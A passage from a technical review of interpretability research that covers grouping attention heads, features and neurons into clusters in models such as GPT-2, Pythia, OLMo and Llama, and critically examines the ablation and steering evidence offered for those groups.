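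The Louvain algorithm then divides the network into communities. It moves heads between communities and merges communities as long as this raises the modularity. Modularity is the share of total link strength that lies inside communities, minus the share expected if the same heads were linked at random. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm finds five communities of 19 to 38 heads, which cover 133 of the 144 heads. Each spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so none resembles a single layer or a few adjacent layers.

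The communities are fairly stable. Nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities and one gave six. The other runs agreed with the first at 0.84 on average, where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance agreement. But Louvain also finds communities in random networks, so a stable partition is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful.

The partition also depends on the coefficient. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared it with a measure that counts all of a head's directions equally. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself, but the highest-ranked pairs did differ substantially.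 Wang's network uses only about the top 4 percent of coefficients, so the other measure could well produce different communities. Wang weights the directions deliberately, since a direction that a head barely uses can carry little information.

### Ablating a 30-head community

Wang ablated only one of the five communities, a group of 30 heads whose function was partly known because it contains the model's five strongest induction heads. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurs in a text and "A" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and copies it. To find that "B", it relies on heads in earlier layers that record, at each token, which token came before it. The community also contains L4H11, the best-known of these previous-token heads in GPT-2 small.

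Each test text consisted of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The model cannot predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Wang measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It averaged 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so copying reduced it by 12.40. The table shows how much of this reduction disappeared when Wang ablated various sets of heads by replacing each head's output with its average. For each set, Wang also ablated five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

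| Heads ablated | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Random sets: median | Random sets: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Much of the mechanism lies outside the five induction heads. Removing the other 25 heads destroys more of the gain than removing those five, even though removing L4H11 alone has almost no effect and removing the remaining 24 has little.

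Whether ablating the whole community has a larger effect than the sum of its parts' separate effects depends on how the community is divided. Wang notes that the joint effect is far larger and interprets this as redundancy. If the induction heads, L4H11 and the other 24 heads are treated as three units, the separate effects add up to 76.2 percent, less than the joint effect of 94.7 percent. If L4H11 and the other 24 form one unit, the separate effects add up to 133.7 percent, more than the joint effect.

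The two calculations differ because the community contains interactions of both signs. The interaction between L4H11 and the 24 heads is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 points. This fits redundancy, since other heads may supply the same information when L4H11 is missing, as backup name movers do for name movers. The interaction between the induction heads and the other 25 heads is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 points. This fits a series connection, since induction heads depend on information from previous-token heads. However, the scale exaggerates this second interaction, because an ablation can hardly destroy much more than 100 percent of the gain, so effects of 60.8 and 72.9 percent could not have added up in full.

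By the merging identity, the −39.0 is also the sum of three interactions: the induction heads with L4H11, the induction heads with the 24, and all three units together. Two more ablations would let us measure each one separately.

It is also unclear how many of the 24 heads contribute to the redundancy, because one good substitute for L4H11 could account for most of the +57.5. The 24 heads' effect of 13.5 percent without L4H11 is not distinguishable from chance, since one of the five random sets destroyed 36.1 percent. Conditional co-ablation with L4H11 as the primary set could rank all 24 heads using 49 ablations.

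The random sets show that the community matters much more for copying than 30 arbitrary heads. They are less useful for judging whether the algorithm put the right heads in the community, because the random sets compared with the whole community contain none of the five induction heads. A stricter control would keep those five and L4H11 and add 24 random heads from the same layers. If that set destroyed much less than 94.7 percent, the clustering would have found something beyond the heads researchers already knew about.

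### Larger models and larger communities

Wang repeated the experiment in five other models, each time with the community that held most of the five strongest induction heads, though in some cases that was only three or four. The last two columns show medians for random sets of heads, which Wang drew again for this comparison. One kind of set has the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the other matches only the total number.

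| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
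| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium provides the best evidence that a group can reveal what tests of individual heads miss. Ablating the five heads that look most like induction heads removes less than 5 percent of the gain, while ablating the community removes 93.4 percent and ablating random sets removes 2 percent. Some of the heads that the individual tests missed may be induction heads that ranked sixth or lower, since Wang kept five in every model regardless of its size.

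The evidence is weaker where communities are large. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all heads, and ablating it also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 small. A model damaged that badly would probably lose many abilities besides copying.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a control that excluded the community, so each random set with matching layers included 222 community heads. These sets destroyed 90.5 percent of the gain, which suggests that about half of the community is enough to do nearly all the damage. Random sets from outside the community destroyed 2.9 percent, but they came largely from different layers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the community from the effect of its layers. In GPT-Neo, random sets did so much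 damage that Wang does not count the result as evidence.

### Heads that focus on the same texts

Weights show which heads could pass information to each other, but not which of these connections a model uses on a given text. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, groups heads by their activity instead:

1. For each of 2,000 texts, record the largest share of attention that each head gives to any single position. A high value means that the head is focused.
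2. Count a head as "on" for the half of the texts where it is most focused, and "off" for the rest.
3. Estimate a coupling for every pair of heads, which measures how well the state of one predicts the state of the other when the states of all other heads are known.
4. Cluster the heads so that those with strong couplings, positive or negative, tend to be in the same group.
5. Zero the outputs of one cluster, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

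The third step uses the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Xu took the idea from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which applies it to learned features. Conditioning on the other heads removes some misleading correlations, such as when two heads are active together only because both depend on a third. But it cannot remove a common cause outside the attention heads, such as the topic of the text or an MLP that both heads read from, and heads that are active together do not necessarily interact.

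Clustering by weights is likely to produce different groups from clustering by activity. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of link, in slightly different ways, and found that the overall correlation between them was −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. The correlation was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M.

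Xu tested OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. Some texts were random tokens ending in the pattern "A B … A", and others were natural text at positions where the next token had occurred earlier.

| Model and texts | Heads in cluster | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | Change in the right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, random tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
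| Pythia 1B, random tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, 637 natural texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, the other 1,363 texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

The logits in the last column are a poor guide to damage, because the loss depends only on the right token's logit relative to the others. For Pythia 1B on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, and Xu argues from this that later layers compensate for the missing heads. But these figures mean that the overall level of the logits fell by 2.95, almost as much as the right token's logit. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent is better evidence that the cluster matters.

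### Five heads and the other eleven in their layer

All five heads in the OLMo 1B cluster are in the model's first layer. Ablating them raised the loss by 1.85, slightly more than the 1.78 from ablating all 16 heads in that layer. Xu concludes that the five heads make essentially all of the layer's contribution to the task, and that the other eleven contribute almost nothing or duplicate what the five do.

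The comparison shows that ablating the eleven heads adds no further loss once the five are gone. But the eleven do affect the intact model. Ablating random sets of five of them, which served as the controls in this test, raised the loss by 0.60 on average. The eleven also affect the output when the five are missing, since ablating them as well raised the correct token's logit from 0.99 to 1.48 and the accuracy from 0.25 to 0.60 percent.

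Xu did not ablate the eleven heads together while leaving the five intact. If that ablation raised the loss, the interaction between the two groups would be negative, which would fit heads in series better than duplicate heads.

It is also doubtful that this result is about copying. Before the ablation, the model predicted the right token in only 1 percent of the texts, and its average loss was 9.47. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which introduced these test texts, drew the tokens A and B from a list of 9,900. Guessing evenly among those 9,900 tokens would give a slightly lower loss of 9.20.

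### A statistically real cluster that fails

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The clusters found from all 2,000 natural texts had almost no relation to the heads' known attention patterns, with an agreement score of 0.006, where 0 is chance.

Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts are in use. Xu divided the texts into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately for each set. This raised the best agreement to 0.191, in a set of 637 texts. Ten random divisions gave a best agreement of 0.085 on average and at most 0.151, so the routing seems to reveal real structure.

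However, ablating a 22-head cluster from this analysis improved the model's predictions. The loss fell by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others, several times the improvement from ablating random sets of heads. If the heads were useful on the texts where Xu found them, ablating them should have raised the loss on those texts.

Xu describes the heads' contribution as mostly noise. Alternatively, the ablation may have made the model less confident. The average loss was 7.65 on the texts outside the set, so the model was often confidently wrong there, and making it less confident could lower the loss even if the heads are useful elsewhere. Zeroing outputs can also put a model into unusual states, which may have contributed.

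The statistical evidence also has limited relevance to this cluster. It shows that the division of all the heads agrees with known attention patterns, but only two of the 22 heads in the tested cluster have a known pattern. The division could therefore be meaningful overall even if this cluster is not.

### Known labels and random controls

The clustering algorithm doesn't use the known attention patterns, but Xu used them when choosing which clusters to test. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* labels a head a previous-token head if it attends to the previous token at least 30 times as strongly as to an average position. Xu tried five numbers of clusters, kept the one whose clusters best matched these labels, and then chose among those clusters based on how many of a cluster's labelled heads shared a label, how isolated the cluster was, and its size. The preferred sizes were based on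 the five-head OLMo cluster. The 25-head Pythia cluster exceeds the limit of 12 heads that Xu gives for that model.

The labels do not depend on the ablation results, so the ablations are a fair test of the chosen clusters. But the ablations do not show how often clusters chosen without labels would matter. Xu's measurements during training also show that labels can be misleading. After 512 training steps, the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B already had a clear attention pattern, but ablating them lowered the loss. In an early version of OLMo 1B, heads that would later attend to the first token did not do so yet, but ablating them already reduced accuracy.

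Li and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing the partition with the highest modularity and checking labels only afterwards. They compared their groups in GPT-2 small with the seven roles that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had assigned to the 26 heads of the name-finding circuit. Agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles. They did not ablate any groups, so their result shows that heads with the same role tend to be active together, but not that the groups matter.

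Li and colleagues shuffled the roles 10,000 times, whereas Wang and Xu each used five random sets per test. A random group would do more damage than all five with probability 1 in 6. Xu also reports the difference in standard deviations, but five values give a poor estimate of the spread. The OLMo cluster on random tokens raised the loss by more than the one on natural text, yet it is only 1.8 standard deviations above its controls, compared with 36 for the other. For the five-head cluster, Xu could have tested every possible control, since there are only 462 ways to choose five of the other eleven heads.

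*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends drawing random control heads from the same layers as the group, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. Xu did this for the random-token texts. For natural text, the random heads seem to come from the whole model, while the clusters lie in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia. The large differences in the natural-text tests may therefore partly reflect the importance of early layers.

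Even a perfect control would show only that a group matters, not that its members work together. Testing for that also requires ablating the members separately, which Xu did not do for any of these clusters. Xu did run this test on four heads in the first layer of a much smaller model, trained to recall a code word from earlier in a text. These heads were chosen using a signal in their outputs during training, not by clustering. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37, while ablating all four together lowered it by 69. Ablating four other heads in the same layer together did not affect accuracy. The excess over 37 points suggests that the four heads can partly compensate for each other's loss, although independent heads can also produce such an excess when the measure is accuracy.

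## Clusters of features in attribution graphs

An attention head can have different functions on different texts, which limits what any clustering of heads can explain. Many researchers therefore study one prompt at a time and use much smaller components, either learned features or single MLP neurons. They mainly use attribution graphs, which show how the components active on a prompt lead to the model's output. Even a short prompt can activate thousands of features, so researchers group similar ones into clusters called supernodes.

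### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built attribution graphs using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

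The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

edge = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t.

Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values from the original run, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. But a feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold, so an edge does not show the effect of ablating its source. Suppose a feature needs an input above 4 and gets 3 from each of two earlier features, so its activation is 6. Ablating either source leaves an input of 3, which switches the feature off and lowers its activation by 6. Ablating both also lowers it by 6. The interaction is therefore 6 − (6 + 6) = −6, but the graph shows only two edges of 3.

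Attribution graphs omit some interactions even before anyone groups their nodes. A graph includes only active features, so it would leave out a dormant backup like those in GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are one ablation away from becoming active. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in the first layer, which made it easier to read but hid the reinforcement.

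Pruning the least influential nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Grouping by hand

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They sorted the features by hand into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". Another path goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

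There is no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar connections, depending on what they want to explain. They generally want members to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their output weights and by the graph's connections, but found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed.

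To test a supernode, Lindsey and colleagues change all its members together, usually by multiplying each activation by a negative number. Multiplying by −1 changes each activation twice as much as setting it to zero would. They then measure the output and the total activation of every other supernode. In the Dallas example, inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". In the most convincing test, they inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

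Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before running these tests, so they did not fit the groups to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of validation "very coarse", partly because they usually report the layer range in which an intervention has the largest effect. They also say manual grouping "likely loses information". Measuring total activation can hide changes in individual members, since one member's increase can offset another's decrease. The tests also don't measure interactions between supernodes.

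Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that makes attribution graphs for models with public weights. Sorting the features in one graph into clusters by hand can take an hour or two, so several research teams have since tried to automate this.

### ADAG: grouping by inputs and outputs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole process from tracing to describing the clusters. Their main experiments use MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. They keep every neuron that accounts for at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens, and give it an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile consists of two lists:

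- The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt.
- The output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to, or subtracts from, the logit of each likely next token.

Both estimates multiply a value by a gradient, which measures how sensitive one quantity is to another, so they can detect influences across long stretches of text. This matters because, beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's position are not enough to explain its activation.

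ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Let A be the similarity of the input lists and C that of the output lists, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear:

S = average of 2AC / (A + C).

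The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but have partly opposite effects, with an output similarity of −0.5. ADAG gives them a combined similarity of 0, while an ordinary mean would give 0.2 and still count them as slightly similar.

But ADAG sets negative similarities to zero before averaging, so it treats two neurons with opposite effects on a prompt the same as two with nothing in common. If two neurons have a similarity of 0.8 on one prompt and opposite effects on three others, their overall similarity is still 0.2.

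ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network. With D as the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, it calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and S now stands for the whole table of similarities. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into k clusters. Arora and colleagues choose k by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medication.

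### Opposing neurons in one cluster

Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. To check whether their clusters mix such neurons, they count the pairs of neurons in each cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every output token. The table gives these pairs as a share of all pairs in the same cluster, for the questions about capitals. The last column is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by the average size.

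| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Variation in size, 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| ADAG with ordinary means, negatives set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| ADAG without the D terms that normalise L | 1.3% | 11.7% | 3.05 |
| k-means on joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Ward clustering on joined profiles | 14.6% | 12.4% | 5.18 |
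| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 7.12 |

The three methods at the bottom join the two lists before comparing neurons, so similar inputs can outweigh opposite outputs. The harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of ADAG's advantage, since an ordinary mean does almost as well. Without normalisation, the harmonic mean does badly at 64 clusters. The methods with many opposing pairs also produce clusters of very unequal size, and a very large cluster is likely to mix neurons that do different things.

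When members of a cluster have opposite effects on an output, their contributions offset each other and the cluster's measured effect is smaller. Suppose three neurons contribute +2, +1 and −2 to the logit of "Austin" and do not interact. Zeroing all three lowers the logit by only 1, but zeroing just the first two lowers it by 3. The average contribution is ⅓, compared with 1.5 without the third neuron. ADAG averages the profiles of a cluster's members before a language model describes the cluster, so opposing neurons can also make the description misleading.

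A low share of opposing pairs does not rule out cancellation, because the measure ignores the size of contributions. If 50 neurons contribute +1 each and one contributes −50, only 3.9 percent of the pairs are opposed, but the total is zero. The measure also doesn't count a pair as opposed if it disagrees on four of five output tokens.

The measure also does not capture interactions, which are part of a cluster's effect by the merging identity. Components b and c of the four-component model would not count as an opposing pair, even though ablating them together has no effect.

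### Steering one cluster at a time

Arora and colleagues tested the clusters by steering them, or multiplying the activations of all the neurons in a cluster by a chosen number. Without steering, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas question. Zeroing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 percent. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Zeroing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4 percent.

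Of the 25 clusters ablated individually on this question, 22 had little effect, with the probability of "Austin" staying between 94 and 98.4 percent. These clusters may be irrelevant to the answer, or some may compensate when another is removed. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating clusters jointly.

The same cluster can also help on one question and hurt on another. On the California question, zeroing the "state name bias" cluster reduced the probability of "Sacramento" to 74.2 percent, while zeroing most other clusters left it above 92 percent. On the Georgia question, zeroing the same cluster gave "Atlanta" its highest probability in any of the tests, 43.6 percent.

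The medication experiment used a prompt from a user who has five pills left over, can't remember which to take next and is in a hurry. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues formed clusters using 150 variants of this prompt, then steered each cluster on the original prompt and sampled 50 answers. Without steering, 28 percent of the answers were harmful.

| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful answers, cluster zeroed | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
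|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters are the clearest successes. Zeroing and doubling each one changes the rate in opposite directions, and for each cluster the larger change is far beyond sampling error. The first cluster responds to the word "pills" and the second to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice.

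The last two labels don't match the results. Zeroing the cluster labeled as deflecting unsafe requests eliminated harmful answers, when it should have increased them. Zeroing the cluster labeled as unsafe framing doubled harmful answers. The labels describe average profiles over many prompts, so they may not fit this one. Later layers may also have compensated for the missing neurons.

Arora and colleagues did not steer clusters together or steer a cluster's members separately in these experiments, so they did not measure interactions between clusters or within them. The percentage of harmful answers would also be a poor measure of interaction between the two most effective clusters, because zeroing the first or doubling the second alone raises it to about 90 percent, leaving little room for a larger joint effect.

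### Other ways to form groups

Three other studies group features by different criteria. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to sort written descriptions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) runs each feature on a few related prompts and groups it by fixed rules. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares the contexts in which features are most active.

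| Study | Members of a group share | Left ungrouped | Interventions on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Similar inputs and effects | Only neurons below the initial threshold | One cluster at a time |
| Patel and colleagues | Similar descriptions | Features for grammar, punctuation or unrelated topics | One supernode per prompt |
| Birardi and Paulo | The same role and name | Features with an unclear or unstable role | Three sets of supernodes, separately and in combination |
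| Cao and colleagues | Similar contexts | Nothing | None |

No study in the table compares a group's joint effect with the effects of its individual members, so interactions inside the groups remain untested.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to describe and group features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Zeroing that supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about five cents.

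The instructions forbid merging a "suppress X" group with the group for X. This rule serves the same purpose as ADAG's harmonic mean, but it works only if the descriptions mention suppression.

The method grouped 60.2 percent of transcoder features but only 21.6 percent of MLP neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because many neurons do not represent a clear concept. However, the neuron graphs were also larger, with 148 neurons on average compared with 45 features, and the extra nodes were less influential. In another test on 15 prompts with human-made groups, the share of transcoder features grouped fell from 54 percent of the top 50 to 45 percent of the top 150, so graph size probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

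Groups of features can look coherent without showing how the model computes its answer. On 20 addition problems, a language model could pick out a group's member from ten candidates 87 percent of the time. But across about 200 such problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups, or supernodes, had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the names described surface details such as particular digits. By contrast, when Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand for 36 + 59, they found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98 but didn't change the tens digit.

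### Grouping by context

Cao and colleagues represent each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by the strength of its activation. The distance between two features is the minimum cost of transforming one set of weighted contexts into the other:

distance = minimum of Σ π_pq · c_pq, summed over contexts p and q.

Here π_pq is the weight moved from context p of one feature to context q of the other, and c_pq is the cost per unit of weight moved, which is lower for more similar contexts. Suppose each feature has two equally weighted contexts, and c_pq is 1 for both pairs under one pairing and 4 for both pairs under the other. The distance uses the pairing with the lower total, so it is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

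The method then sorts 50 nodes into 5 supernodes or 200 nodes into 20. A language model captioned half of each group and tried to identify the rest from the caption. For 50-node graphs in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for four other grouping methods. In GPT-2 small, one older method did equally well on graphs of this size.

This distance does not account for a feature's effects. Two features that respond to "Dallas" in the same contexts would be close even if one promoted "Austin" and the other suppressed it. Arora and colleagues designed their similarity formula to keep such pairs apart. Cao and colleagues advise leaving features near a boundary between groups unassigned, but a feature whose contexts place it well inside a group can still have effects that oppose those of the other members.

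### Probe prompting and combinations of supernodes

Birardi and Paulo also used Gemma-2-2B, with a cross-layer transcoder. They ran each feature on four or five probe prompts that resemble the original. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the probes it was also active on other words, but always just before "capital", so the rules classified it as "Say (capital)". Other roles cover features that respond to one word, to a family of related words, or more broadly across the prompt.

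For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human-made version grouped 21 features into five. To compare the two, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for each of the 49 other states and amplified those for Texas. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human-made ones, so the extra features made little difference.

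Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer to the target capital in 72.8 percent of cases, with the best combination of supernodes and strength chosen for each pair. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded in 0.7 percent. But in three of the four subject areas tested, random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Lowering the original answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a supernode has the right members, and changing the answer to a specific alternative is much better evidence.

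Birardi and Paulo also tested which supernodes to swap, dividing them into an input field (such as the city), an intermediate field (the state) and an answer field (the capital). For books, the fields are a character, the book and its author; for products, the product, the company and its founder. The table shows how often swapping each combination of fields produced the target answer at a fixed strength.

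| Fields swapped | States | Books | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Intermediate | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Answer | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Input and intermediate | 15.8% | 15.6% | 2.3% |
| Input and answer | 15.9% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% |

If the success rate without a swap is zero, each column is a complete coarse game with three units. For books, the interaction between the character and book fields is 15.6 − 8.9 − 63.3 = −56.6 percentage points. The three-way interaction is only +1.1 points, so pairwise interactions account for almost the entire drop to 5.6 percent when all three fields are swapped. A researcher who swapped all three only as one unit would conclude that these supernodes hardly matter, although swapping two of the fields succeeds 66.7 percent of the time.

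These interactions may partly reflect intervention strength. The table uses an amplification factor of 20, but when Birardi and Paulo searched for better strengths, most successful swaps used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. Amplifying a third field by a factor of 20 may simply disrupt the model more. Repeating all seven combinations at a lower strength would show how much of the −56.6 remains.

Each field can also contain supernodes that conflict. In a failed swap from Scout Finch to Huckleberry Finn, Birardi and Paulo amplified 176 features, including 64 in a "Finn" supernode and 65 in an "uckleberry" supernode. The model produced neither "Mark Twain" nor a book title. They attribute the failure to interference between the two supernodes, but they would have to amplify each one separately to confirm this.

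## Circuits searched for at the level of blocks, heads and neurons

Feature clusters mostly explain one prompt at a time. Researchers who want a circuit for a whole task usually search among attention heads and MLPs, treating each as indivisible. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) searches at several sizes in a single run by attaching an adjustable switch, called a mask, to every attention block, MLP, head and neuron, and training all the masks together. GPT-2 small needs about 55,000 masks: 12 for attention blocks, 12 for MLPs, 144 for heads and the rest for neurons. "Neurons" here include the individual numbers in the outputs of heads and MLPs.

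### How the masks work

The model processes two sentences side by side. One might be "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", which calls for a number above 50. The other is a corrupted version with the year 1901, for which almost any number will do. Each unit passes on a mixture of its two outputs:

m · (output on the clean sentence) + (1 − m) · (output on the corrupted sentence),

where the mask m lies between 0 and 1.

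A unit with a mask of 0 still runs, but on the wrong sentence. As in other patching experiments, the circuit therefore contains only the parts that distinguish the two sentences, and the task may need other parts too.

Training minimises

(1 − λ) · (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ · (expected number of masks that are not 0).

The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The task loss is positive until the right answer leads the wrong one by a set margin, after which it is zero. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Haider and colleagues scale the last term so that the many neurons do not outweigh the few blocks.

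During training, the masks vary randomly, and gradient descent adjusts how likely each one is to be on. After training, Haider and colleagues set each mask permanently to on or off. If a block's mask is off, they also switch off everything inside the block, including neurons whose own masks are on.

### How small the circuits are

Haider and colleagues tested three tasks in GPT-2 small: working out who receives something (names), choosing the pronoun that matches a name (pronouns), and completing a range of years (years). The last column gives the result for Edge Pruning, an earlier method that trains masks mainly on the connections between heads and MLPs.

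| Task | Heads kept | MLPs kept | Hidden MLP neurons kept | Accuracy | KL divergence from full model | KL divergence, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 34 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 26.4% | 95.8% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Pronouns | 32 of 144 | 3 of 12 | 8.9% | 98.4% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Years | 9 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 9.1% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Edge Pruning was about as accurate as Haider and colleagues' method and kept every MLP and more heads, but on the name and pronoun tasks its circuits matched the full model's predictions much more closely. It also kept fewer connections on those tasks, 5.2 percent against 6.3 percent for names and 1.1 percent against 5.3 percent for pronouns. Haider and colleagues' figures are too high because they count all surviving parts as connected to one another. When they pruned connections as well, the shares fell to 2.9 and 1.2 percent. Which method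 finds the smaller circuit therefore depends on whether one counts parts or connections.

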